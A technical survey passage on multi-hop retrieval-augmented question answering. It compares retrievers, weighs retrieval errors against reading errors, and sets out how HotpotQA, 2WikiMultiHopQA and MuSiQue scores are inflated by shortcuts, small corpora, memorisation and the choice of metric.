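In October 2026, Kang and Li published a comparison of full-chain coverage on MuSiQue. The table also gives the number of words retrieved per MuSiQue question, and the number of calls and median time per question across three benchmarks.

| Method | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Words | Calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 46% | 7% | 1% | 870 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
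| HippoRAG 2 | 53% | 8% | 0% | 500 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| LinearRAG | 61% | 28% | 19% | 4,110 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| IRCoT | 76% | 37% | 7% | 780 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Self-Ask | 83% | 41% | 14% | 2,590 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| DeFT-RAG | 76% | 46% | 18% | 390 | 4.8 | 9.9 |

HippoRAG 2 did better than a single search on two-hop questions but about the same on longer ones. It usually found the first bridge entity but not the next. For the question about Greyhound buses and *Darlings*, it found Kevin Drew but no passage about his band or Toronto. LinearRAG did much better on long chains, partly because it gave the reader eight times as much text as HippoRAG 2. The extra text can make the evidence harder to use. DeFT-RAG, which writes one sub-question at a time, covered about as many four-hop chains as LinearRAG with less than a tenth of the text.

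DeFT-RAG is Kang and Li's own system, and their run of HippoRAG 2 seems weaker than the published one. Its coverage of 53%, 8% and 0% would give a recall of about 0.74 for the mix of hops in Bao and Shi's MuSiQue sample if every incomplete chain lacked only one passage. Many lack more than one, so the recall would be lower than that, whereas Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues measured 0.747. Kang and Li used a different embedding model, which may explain part of the gap.

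The weakness on long chains is probably real, though. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues examined 100 incomplete chains, and 74 of them had three or four hops, although such questions made up only 46.5% of Bao and Shi's sample. The weakness also fits the results from Guo and colleagues, who found that adding repeated searches to HippoRAG 2 helped mostly on bridge questions.

For two-hop questions like those in HotpotQA, a graph may be enough. With the newer model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the reader, a judge accepted 85.7% of LinearRAG's answers on HotpotQA and 87.1% of DeFT-RAG's, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was larger on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where LinearRAG scored 83.0% and DeFT-RAG 86.7%. On MuSiQue, they scored 47.5% and 63.6%, so DeFT-RAG's extra language model calls are much easier to justify when questions have longer chains.

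## Why can the answer be wrong when the evidence was retrieved?

A reader model can receive every gold passage and still answer wrongly. It may overlook a sentence, attach a fact to the wrong person, rely on a distractor or decline to answer. Researchers disagree about whether these reading errors now outnumber retrieval errors. Zarrinkia and colleagues say the main bottleneck is reasoning, while Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, say it is retrieval. The two groups tested different readers on different corpora and counted evidence differently.

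### How many errors come from reading?

Zarrinkia and colleagues tested KET-RAG, which uses a graph to retrieve about 10,000 tokens of passages, entity descriptions and relations. They counted a wrong answer as a reasoning failure if the text of the correct answer appeared anywhere in that context.

The retrieved text contained the answer for 90.8% of HotpotQA questions, 81.0% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 77.2% of MuSiQue questions, but Llama-3.3-70B answered only 78.0%, 48.8% and 35.2% correctly. Zarrinkia and colleagues attribute 73% to 84% of the errors made by a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to reasoning. The published accuracies imply a share of 71% to 77% for the 70B model, so using the larger model changes the share only slightly.

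These failures include "I don't know" responses, which the 70B model gave to 34.8% of questions on 2WikiMultiHopQA. They made up about two-thirds of its errors.

Some of the errors were clearly reading errors, because a new prompt fixed them without changing the retrieved text. With this prompt, the model first writes the question as a database query and then looks up each unknown in turn. For a question about a river two steps downstream of Paradise Creek, the model writes that the creek flows into an unknown river y and that y flows into the answer. The prompt raised the 70B model's accuracy from 48.8% to 61.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 35.2% to 43.8% on MuSiQue and from 78.0% to 80.2% on HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, the model also declined fewer questions, so lucky guesses may account for part of that gain.

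### When the answer is present but the chain is not

The answer's text can appear in the context by accident. For example, a search for who founded the company that distributed *La La Land* might return a passage about Damien Chazelle that mentions the film, and a passage about another film, *Downfall*, that names the answer, Bernd Eichinger, as its producer.

| Name | In the context? | Needed for the answer-text test | Needed for the whole-chain test |
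|---|---|---|---|
| La La Land | yes | no | yes |
| Summit Entertainment | no | no | yes |
| Bernd Eichinger | yes | yes | yes |
| Cause of a wrong answer | | reasoning | retrieval |

This failure counts as a reader error under the answer-text test, although nothing in the context connects Eichinger with *La La Land* and a careful reader would decline to answer. The whole-chain test correctly classifies it as a search error, because the bridge entity is missing.

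Zarrinkia and colleagues also ran this stricter test, which they call "bridging-entity coverage". They took the required names from each benchmark's annotations. For 2WikiMultiHopQA, these are all the subjects and objects in the evidence triples. For MuSiQue, they are the answers to every step. For HotpotQA, they are the titles of the two gold passages plus the final answer.

The table shows how the choice of test affects the 70B model's results. The shares in the fourth column are calculated from the model's published accuracies.

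| Benchmark | Answer text present | Whole chain present | Errors blamed on reading, answer-text test | Errors blamed on reading, whole-chain test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90.8% | 88.2% | 77% | 70.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 81.0% | 66.0% | 72% | 46.5% |
| MuSiQue | 77.2% | 69.4% | 71% | 60.2% |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, retrieval now causes slightly more than half of the errors (53.5%). Bridge-comparison questions probably explain part of this change, because they usually name the answer, which can appear in the context even if the search found neither bridge entity.

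Reading errors remain common under the stricter test. The figures imply that even when the context contained every required name, the 70B model got about 18% of HotpotQA questions wrong, 36% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 56% of MuSiQue questions.

Even the whole-chain test can pass when evidence is missing. If the search for the *La La Land* question also returned a passage about some other film that Summit Entertainment distributed, all three names would be present, but the information about who founded the company would be missing. The test can also fail when the evidence is present, because it misses names that are spelled differently in the passage.

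In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) measured how much name matching overstates the evidence at a single hop. A language model judged whether the passages retrieved so far answered each MuSiQue sub-question. The passages contained the text of the intermediate answer for 59.8% of hops, but the model found enough information for only 49.1%.

### Sentences that have lost their subject

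Some systems retrieve single sentences instead of passages, because a sentence can match a query more precisely. But a sentence taken out of its passage may not say whom it is about. Lee and Lim give the example of two retrieved sentences that each begin "He won the Academy Award for Best Actor". One is about Daniel Day-Lewis and the other about Tom Hanks, and the reader can't tell which is which.

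The DER-RAG system restores the name of each passage's main subject. A language model identifies that subject in advance, at a total cost of $1.15 for 5,927 passages. After a search, the system puts the name in front of every sentence from the passage. The search still uses the original sentences, so its results don't change.

One question asks for the Roud Folk Song Index number, a catalogue number, of the nursery rhyme that inspired *What Are Little Girls Made Of?* ChainRAG identified the rhyme and wrote a good sub-question. It then retrieved several sentences that each gave a number but used "it" instead of a name, and it chose the wrong number. DER-RAG chose the right one when the sentences included the names.

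Lee and Lim report three experiments on the effect of adding the name. The table gives the change in exact match (EM), in points.

| Text given to the reader | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed retrieved sentences, main reported result | +9.24 | +9.08 | +5.18 |
| Sentences retrieved by a simple RAG system | −0.5 | +7.5 | +5.5 |
| All supplied passages, split into sentences | −0.5 | +1.5 | +2.0 |

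The other two experiments don't show the large gain on MuSiQue. They used 200 questions per benchmark, so any gain must be a multiple of 0.5 points. The main result, a gain of 9.24 points, must therefore come from different data or a different calculation.

The name probably helps, but how much is uncertain. F1 rose on every benchmark, by 3.0 to 9.5 points with the simple RAG system and by 1.6 to 3.2 points with the supplied passages. The smaller gain with supplied passages makes sense, because the reader then has all the neighboring sentences and can often work out who "he" is. A search that returns only a few sentences may leave out the one with the name.

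### More passages but few more correct answers

Retrieving more passages can complete the chain of evidence without improving the answers much, as Kang and Li found on 92 MuSiQue questions that one search could answer. They ran the same test on 135 such questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA. They also gave the reader, GPT-4o-mini, only the gold passages from each search.

| Passages given to the reader | MuSiQue, full chain | MuSiQue, accuracy | 2Wiki, full chain | 2Wiki, accuracy |
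|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 62% | 0.620 | 87% | 0.733 |
| Top 10 | 88% | 0.630 | 98% | 0.748 |
| Only the gold passages in the top 5 | 62% | 0.663 | 87% | 0.800 |
| Only the gold passages in the top 10 | 88% | 0.793 | 98% | 0.874 |

On MuSiQue, removing the distractors from the ten passages gave the reader about 15 more correct answers, while increasing the number of passages from five to ten had added only one. The reader could therefore use the evidence, but often failed to when it was mixed with other passages. A real system can't remove distractors this well, because the gold passages aren't labeled.

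A different experiment found much less harm from distractors. *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support* (2026) compared deleting the gold text with deleting a similar length of distractor text. Deleting gold text lowered F1 by 0.241 to 0.615, while deleting distractors changed it by at most 0.063, usually upward. The reader was a 14-billion-parameter model with a trained adapter, which may have made it better at ignoring distractors. The experiment left other distractors in place, so it didn't measure the effect of removing them all.

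The kind of distractor matters too. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models become less accurate, and write longer reasoning, as distractors become more similar to the question. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found that the harm doesn't grow in proportion to the share of hard distractors. Similarity search selects text that resembles the question, so for the Kiss and Tell question it would favor the passage about the film's sequel.

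The reader also has to recognize every gold passage. According to *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), the reader's chance of success depends on the gold passage it recognizes least well, which the paper calls the "weakest link effect". The positions of the gold passages in the context affected the results, but the distance between them made little difference. The second-hop passage may often be the weakest link because it shares so little wording with the question, but the experiment didn't test this, since it varied position and not wording.

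Cutting the retrieved text can help or hurt, depending on the model that reads it. Zarrinkia and colleagues removed about 60% of KET-RAG's text by keeping mainly what the graph connected to names in the question. With the ordinary prompt, the 70B model gained 3.5 points on average, but the 8B model lost 2.9.

A weak search can also hurt answers more than the distractors it removes would have. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters read either the full context for 2WikiMultiHopQA questions or a selection made by word matching. All three did better with the full context. For example, Qwen2.5-14B scored an F1 of 0.549 with the full context and 0.378 with the selection.

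### Longer chains and better searches

Retrieval is a bigger problem on longer chains. In the MuSiQue experiment by Mo and colleagues, the passages answered 68.5% of sub-questions at the first hop but only 18.5% at the fourth. In about 9% of cases at every hop, the search had found the gold passage but the judge couldn't find the needed fact. Because that share stayed steady, missing passages explain the decline.

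That 9% comes from a strict criterion for whether the search found the gold passage for a hop. With the looser criterion behind the paper's main result, the figure is 27.3%, compared with 30.7% for missing passages. The claim that nearly half of the failures can't be fixed by better retrieval depends on the looser criterion. Some of these failures may not be reading errors either, because the gold passage sometimes doesn't state the fact clearly.

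*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) also found many retrieval failures in a manual check of 100 wrong MuSiQue answers from a 7-billion-parameter search agent. Irrelevant results after a reasonable query caused 48 of the errors. In another 19, the agent had the right facts but combined them wrongly or otherwise failed to give the right answer.

A system may still get many answers wrong after it finds the missing passages. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-4o-mini agent a list of open sub-questions and had it search until it resolved them all, without changing the retriever or corpus. The table shows how many of 1,000 MuSiQue questions the agent got wrong for each reason. The counts are rounded from published percentages and leave out disputes over grading.

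| Cause of the wrong answer | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| A gold passage was never retrieved | 382 | 234 |
| Reasoning error | about 50 | about 140 |
| Declined to answer | about 40 | about 70 |
| All wrong answers | 551 | 533 |

The list appears to have removed 148 retrieval failures but reduced total errors by only 18. Wei and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moved from finding evidence to checking whether it is sufficient.

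Part of that shift comes from how Wei and colleagues labeled the errors. If the agent with the list marked a sub-question as resolved too early, they counted a reasoning error, even when a gold passage was missing. They counted the same mistake by the agent without the list as a retrieval failure. The true fall in retrieval failures is therefore probably smaller than 148.

The gain in accuracy is also unclear. The paper reports a rise from 44.9% to 50.2%, but 533 errors in 1,000 questions would mean an accuracy of 46.7%. With another embedding model, accuracy rose by only half a percentage point.

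On benchmarks with shorter chains, reading errors can cause most of the wrong answers. *SupportChain* (2026) uses small readers and checks the quotes that support each reasoning step. In its tests on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, most wrong answers from a single run came when the reader had all the gold passages. In one failure, the reader relied on a quote about a meeting on a different date and identified the wrong leader at the second hop.

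### What changes with stronger readers

Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2024. Banerjee and colleagues tested newer ones on MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark of questions that need two to four facts from different news articles. They split 609 articles into 6,296 chunks and searched once per question with an embedding model. The top ten chunks contained at least one of the needed facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%.

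They then gave the models every gold article along with 20 random distractor articles, about 241,000 characters in total.

| Model | Accuracy with ten retrieved chunks | Accuracy with every gold article supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 78% |

Supplying the articles removed 61% to 65% of each model's errors, which is good evidence that this search was the larger problem. The exact share is uncertain because the sample had only 50 questions and the random distractors were probably easier to ignore than the chunks a search would return. GPT-5 answered 60% of questions correctly even though the search had found all the evidence for only 19%, so it must often have guessed, used its memory or managed without one of the gold facts.

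The two set-ups make the contrast with Zarrinkia and colleagues less surprising. KET-RAG searched a small pool and returned about 10,000 tokens, so it usually found the answer but gave a weaker model a lot to read. In the ten-chunk test, Banerjee and colleagues gave stronger models only about 2,600 tokens from a single search. Neither result shows which problem is larger for a strong model with iterative retrieval.

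Newer models are much better at using two separate facts. When Banerjee and colleagues hid two facts among up to a million characters of unrelated statements, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of questions correctly. That test was easy because the other statements were unrelated. A harder test used book text and required models to cite both a main fact and a supporting one. GPT-4o cited the main fact 71.3% of the time but the supporting one only 20.9%, while GPT-5 cited the main fact 95.1% of the time and the supporting one 98.6%.

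*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested even newer models on charts, tables and complex page layouts in PDF documents. Only about 15% of the table and layout questions need more than one page, so it mainly tests whether extra or missing pages make a model's answers worse. When the models read all the pages, they received long documents in batches.

| Model | Gold pages only | Top three retrieved pages | All pages |
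|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 51.7% | 46.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 lost 2.6 points when it read every page, but 6.8 when it relied on the search. For Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, most of the loss with retrieved pages came from questions where the search missed a gold page. Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse even when the search found every gold page, often citing the right page but taking the wrong value from it.

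Even the strongest models made many errors when given only the gold pages, especially on questions about tables. When Sourati and colleagues added a text transcription of the tables to those pages, GPT-5.4's accuracy on table questions rose by 13.2 points.

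## How far can the benchmark scores be trusted?

A high score on HotpotQA or 2WikiMultiHopQA does not prove that a system found the bridge entity. The reader model may get the answer from a single passage or from its training data, and many recent experiments search pools so small that the second-hop passage is easy to retrieve. The scores are more useful for comparing systems tested with the same reader model, corpus and measure, though choosing a different measure can reverse their ranking.

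### Answering from a single passage

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) tested HotpotQA with a BERT-based model that read the question with one passage at a time, so it could not combine passages. For each passage, the model produced an answer and a score for how likely the passage was to contain no answer. The final answer came from the passage with the lowest score. With the ten supplied passages, the model reached an F1 of 67.1 on the dev set. The best system on the public leaderboard at the time scored 69.8 on the test set.

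People can also answer many bridge questions without seeing both gold passages. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 of these questions but withheld the gold passage that lacks the answer, which is usually the first-hop passage. The students' F1 was 82.1, compared with 87.4 for another group who saw all ten passages.

The Kiss and Tell question is one of their examples. Only one of its ten passages is about an actress with a government position, so a reader can ignore the film. Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by whether they required both passages:

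| Type of bridge question | Share |
|---|---|
| Requires both passages | 27% |
| Only one supplied passage fits the kind of answer requested | 35% |
| Part of the question is enough to find the answer | 26% |
| Asks for a single fact | 8% |
| Wrong or ambiguous reference answer | 4% |

A question in the third row asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had only one founder, so the rest of the description isn't needed to answer the question.

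These shortcuts help the reader more than the search, because they work only if the passage with the answer is already among those the reader is given. For a bridge question, a single search usually misses that passage. The 35% of questions with weak distractors may need both hops when the system searches all of Wikipedia, which covers many actresses with government posts. But the 26% and 8% need only one hop in any corpus. About a third of the bridge questions in this sample therefore don't test whether a system can find a bridge entity, even in the full-wiki setting.

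The single-passage model's weakness does show in full-wiki search, where its F1 fell to 38.4, about 10 points behind the best system at the time. With ten supplied passages, it was less than 3 points behind.

Harder distractors only partly solve the problem. When Min and colleagues replaced the usual eight distractors with passages their model had wrongly identified as the source of the answer, the model's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. Retraining it on these harder distractors brought its F1 back up to 60.1.

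In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) had a model score each sentence separately. It chose a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice. One question asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. A sentence about The Oberoi Group calls it a hotel company with its head office in Delhi, so a model can identify that sentence from its wording alone. Choosing a sentence is easier than answering the question, though, because a sentence can contain several plausible answers.

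Chen and Durrett also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options. A model that saw no passages chose correctly 68.0% of the time, and two models that read the passages scored only 68.8% and 70.0%. The wrong options were random names from the passages, so a model could often rule them out by type.

### Did 2WikiMultiHopQA remove the shortcuts?

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* repeated the single-passage experiment to test whether the filters in 2WikiMultiHopQA's program prevent such shortcuts. The model's F1 was 64.6 on HotpotQA and 55.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

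A single-passage model's low score on the dev and test sets is weak evidence for the design of the questions. In cross-validation over all the generated questions, the single-passage model averaged an F1 of 86.7. The dev and test sets contain only questions it failed, so a similar model should do worse on them regardless of how the program wrote them.

Trivedi and colleagues compared the benchmarks on more equal terms when they introduced MuSiQue. They trained models on 20,000 questions from each benchmark and hid part of the input. The last row of the table shows how accurately a model picked out the gold passages.

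| Input and score | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, answer F1 | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Question and one passage, answer F1 | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Passages without the question, answer F1 | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Passages without the question, gold-passage F1 | 67.6 | 92.0 | 0.0 |

2WikiMultiHopQA clearly has regularities of its own, because a model that was not given the question still identified the gold passages almost perfectly and scored an F1 of 50.1 on the answers. Guessing accounts for part of that score, since 31.2% of the benchmark's answers are yes or no, and random guessing would get about half of those right. The gold passages may also stand out because one names the subject of the other, as the *La La Land* passage names Summit Entertainment. The benchmark has only 35 relations, so a model could often guess the missing question.

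Scores also depend on the choice of distractors. When Trivedi and colleagues took MuSiQue's distractors from all of Wikipedia, a model that was not given the question reached a gold-passage F1 of 66.4. The same model scored zero when the distractors were gold passages from other questions.

Near-perfect passage selection on 2WikiMultiHopQA therefore doesn't prove that a system can do multi-hop retrieval. Supervised selectors such as the one in *End-to-End Beam Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2023) choose only among the 10 or 20 passages supplied with each question. The best selector Trivedi and colleagues trained reached a gold-passage F1 of 99.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, about the same as people (99.3) but only seven points higher than the model that couldn't see the question. On MuSiQue, their best selector scored 79.2 and people scored 93.9.

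This clue is much less useful in a pooled corpus. Thousands of passages there belong to some question's evidence chain, so a system has to use the question to tell which ones it needs.

### What the reader already knows

Kang and Li tested GPT-4o-mini with and without the results of a single search. On HotpotQA, a judge accepted 52.7% of its answers without the search results and 79.9% with them. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share rose from 41.0% to 65.9%. About two-thirds of the HotpotQA score might therefore not depend on the search.

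A correct answer can hide a retrieval failure, because the reader model may have produced it from memory. For example, if the search finds the passage about *Kiss and Tell*, which names Shirley Temple, but misses the passage about Temple herself, the model may still produce her government post from memory.

A simple model shows how this affects comparisons:

accuracy = c · a + (1 − c) · m

Here c is full-chain coverage, a is the reader's accuracy when it has the whole chain, and m is its accuracy when part of the chain is missing. Suppose a is 0.9 and a better retriever raises c from 0.6 to 0.8. If the reader can't answer without the whole chain (m = 0), accuracy rises by 18 points, from 54% to 72%. If it correctly answers half of the questions with incomplete chains (m = 0.5), accuracy rises by only 8 points, from 74% to 82%. The more questions a reader can answer from memory, the higher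 a weak retriever scores and the less accuracy rises when retrieval improves.

Researchers can measure the effect by changing the facts. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, generated two corpora of more than 6,000 documents with identical structure. One uses real names and the other invented ones, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Each multi-hop question exists in both versions. The advantage from memory is the difference in performance:

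KA = P_real − P_synthetic

Retrieval reduced this gap but did not close it. Scores on questions about famous people and places therefore probably overstate how well the same system would do on a company's internal documents.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested reading without retrieval in *MemoReason*. They took 100 Wikipedia introductions, wrote 12 questions for each, and made ten versions with fictional names, dates and numbers. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, all nine models did significantly worse on the fictional versions. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, lost 7.0 points. The largest significant drop for any type of question was 15.7 points.

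When the models failed a fictional question, they rarely gave the real-world answer, so simple recall is not the main reason for the drop. Familiar names seem to make a text easier to reason about in some other way. Tighidet and colleagues also criticize CofCA, an earlier benchmark with altered facts, for using different questions in its factual and fictional sets, so the gap between its scores on the two sets could come from the questions themselves.

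Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, kept MuSiQue's questions but rewrote the gold passages so that every intermediate answer was fictional. They then added false chains that leave the correct one at different hops. The table gives exact match (EM):

| Passages given to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original gold passages | 35.0 | 59.1 |
| Rewritten gold passages | 24.8 | 50.9 |
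| Rewritten gold passages and false chains | 19.3 | 47.7 |
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper's main results list Gemini's score in the third condition as 44.3, so the exact effect of the false chains is uncertain. The questions also still name real people and works, so the rewritten passages contradict what a model learned about them in training. This may cause a problem that private documents wouldn't. *SynthWorlds* and *MemoReason* largely avoid the conflict by renaming everything.

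### How a small corpus hides the bridge problem

Kang and Li measured 79.9% for a single search on HotpotQA, but they searched a pool of 9,811 passages, about 1/533 of the number in the full-wiki corpus.

If the pool were a random sample of Wikipedia, a gold passage ranked below 1,000 others on all of Wikipedia would rank below only about two in the pool, so a search that returns five passages would usually find it. The pool is harder than a random sample because it includes each question's eight distractors. But those were chosen by word matching, so the pool lacks many of the passages that would confuse an embedding model.

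Published recall scores differ widely. On HotpotQA's full-wiki setting, *Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval* (2020) reports a recall@10 of 0.291 and a recall@20 of 0.368 for a tf-idf search. In the small pool, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues' embedding search had a recall@5 of 0.945. The corpus explains only part of this difference, because the newer embedding search is also much stronger than tf-idf. Even on all of Wikipedia, Qi and colleagues' tuned BM25 search had a recall@10 of about 0.62.

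An experiment by Min and colleagues separates two effects of a large corpus. They used the same single-passage model throughout:

| Passages given to the model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Two gold passages and eight distractors | 67.1 |
| 500 search results plus the two gold passages | 53.1 |
| 500 search results | 39.1 |

The score fell 14 points when hundreds of search results replaced the eight distractors, even though the gold passages were still included. It fell another 14 when the gold passages that the search had missed were removed. Neither problem shows up when a benchmark supplies ten passages, and both are smaller when the system searches a small pool.

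A small pool also leaves iterative retrieval less to improve. With GPT-4o-mini, DeFT-RAG beat a single search by 7.5 points on HotpotQA, but by 19.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 21.7 on MuSiQue. Someone who looked only at HotpotQA could conclude that repeated searches are hardly worth running.

Full-wiki results can also overstate how well a system would work on other collections. HotpotQA pairs most passages through Wikipedia's hyperlinks, so following links from the first-hop passage often leads to the second. In the 2020 comparison, adding linked passages to the tf-idf results raised recall@10 from 0.291 to 0.500. *HopRetriever* (2020) likewise starts from the 500 best tf-idf results and retrieves further documents step by step from there. Emails, contracts and reports often have no such links, so a system that relies on links may do much worse outside Wikipedia.

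### When answer scores disagree

The same answers can produce different rankings. Kang and Li scored each system on 2WikiMultiHopQA in three ways, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader:

| System | EM | F1 | Accepted by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 45.9% | 55.3 | 65.9% |
| LinearRAG | 45.0% | 61.1 | 78.6% |
| Self-Ask | 58.9% | 69.5 | 84.9% |
| IRCoT | 61.9% | 70.1 | 76.7% |
| Hi-Q | 63.1% | 72.0 | 81.2% |

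LinearRAG scores slightly lower than a single search on exact match (EM), but the judge accepted its answers 12.7 percentage points more often. Self-Ask ranks third on EM and F1 but first according to the judge.

Changing the reader model can change the scores just as much. LightRAG's EM on HotpotQA rose from zero with GPT-4o-mini to 40.0% with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, while the share of answers the judge accepted rose only from 69.6% to 81.6%.

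A model that judges answers can also make mistakes. Tighidet and colleagues compared their judge's grades with people's on 200 answers and found complete agreement, which suggests an error rate below about 1.5%. This result applies only to their judge and questions. Kang and Li had two models grade each other's answers, so each model's scores came from a different judge.

Some reference answers are wrong, ambiguous or unsupported by the passages. These faults affected 4% of the HotpotQA bridge questions that Min and colleagues classified and 8% of a 2WikiMultiHopQA sample. HotpotQA's passages date from 2017, so a system that searches newer text could lose points for correctly naming the current holder of an office. Neither analysis measured how often this happens.

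These problems limit how high a system can score. Trivedi and colleagues had people answer 125 questions from each benchmark with the passages supplied. The participants' F1 was 84.5 on HotpotQA and 83.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. When Yun and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 81.5 and 82.9, almost as high as the participants.

HotpotQA also no longer separates strong readers well. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 63.7 and 66.3 EM on HotpotQA, but between 47.7 and 59.1 on MuSiQue. A one-point gain on HotpotQA may reflect only a closer match to the expected wording.

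A higher F1 doesn't necessarily make a system more useful. Schuff and colleagues built a model designed to answer only from the sentences it presented as its explanation. Its answer F1 was 60.0, compared with 63.8 for the model they started from, but only 1.5% of its answers came from outside the explanation, down from 11.6%. In their user study, people were better at judging whether an answer was right with the new models.

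### Recent results and what can be compared

There is no single best score on either benchmark, because each setting measures something different. The table lists strong results from 2025 and 2026:

| Setting | System | HotpotQA | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages supplied, F1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.5 | 82.9 |
| Small pool, recall@5 | BridgeRAG | 0.988 | 0.953 |
| Small pool, accepted by judge | DeFT-RAG, Qwen3.6 reader | 87.1% | 86.7% |
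| Small pool, EM | DeFT-RAG, Qwen3.6 reader | 65.8% | 71.6% |
| All of Wikipedia, EM | Search-R1, Qwen2.5-7B reader | 43.3% | 38.2% |

The small pools contain 9,811 passages for HotpotQA and 6,119 for 2WikiMultiHopQA.

The table's rows do not form a ranking, because the metrics and test settings differ. Bacellar reports recall for BridgeRAG, which measures whether it found the right passages, not whether a reader model could use them. DeFT-RAG's EM on HotpotQA is 22.5 points higher than Search-R1's, but DeFT-RAG used a larger reader model and searched a corpus hundreds of times smaller. Search-R1 dates from 2025 and used a small model, so current systems can probably do better on all of Wikipedia. Yun and colleagues' MuSiQue scores are identical to the ones they label "oracle", so they seem to have supplied only gold passages, which is easier than the ten-passage setting.

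Training also affects the comparison between DeFT-RAG and BridgeRAG, because DeFT-RAG's decision model was trained on both benchmarks' training questions and BridgeRAG had no such training. Kang and Li also chose one threshold using test questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, although nearby values changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Comparisons within one of Kang and Li's tables are much more reliable, because the systems used the same reader, embedding model, corpus and judge.

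### What newer tests change

MuSiQue is designed to make shortcuts fail. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p. If it follows the whole chain, it answers a k-hop question correctly with probability p^k. If it instead answers the last step without the earlier ones, it succeeds with some probability r, however long the chain is. With p = 0.9 and four hops, following the whole chain works 66% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time is the better strategy. Trivedi and colleagues therefore wanted r to be lower than p^k.

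Filtering out such questions lowered the F1 of a model that read only one passage from 59.2 to 32.0. Preventing related questions from appearing in both the training and test sets had an even larger effect. With an ordinary random split, the same model scored 85.1.

Trivedi and colleagues also made a second version of each question with the evidence for one step removed. A system gets credit only if it answers the first version and recognizes that the second has no answer. Under this rule, the single-passage model's F1 fell from 35.7 to 2.3. The test is useful for retrieval systems because they often have to decide whether a passage is missing.

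Even a careful benchmark becomes less reliable as models learn more facts. MuSiQue excluded questions that models at the time could answer without the text, but Gu and colleagues point out that by 2025 Llama-3.3-70B had an F1 of over 26 on it with no documents. Their own program can generate a new corpus with different invented names whenever an old one may have ended up in training data.
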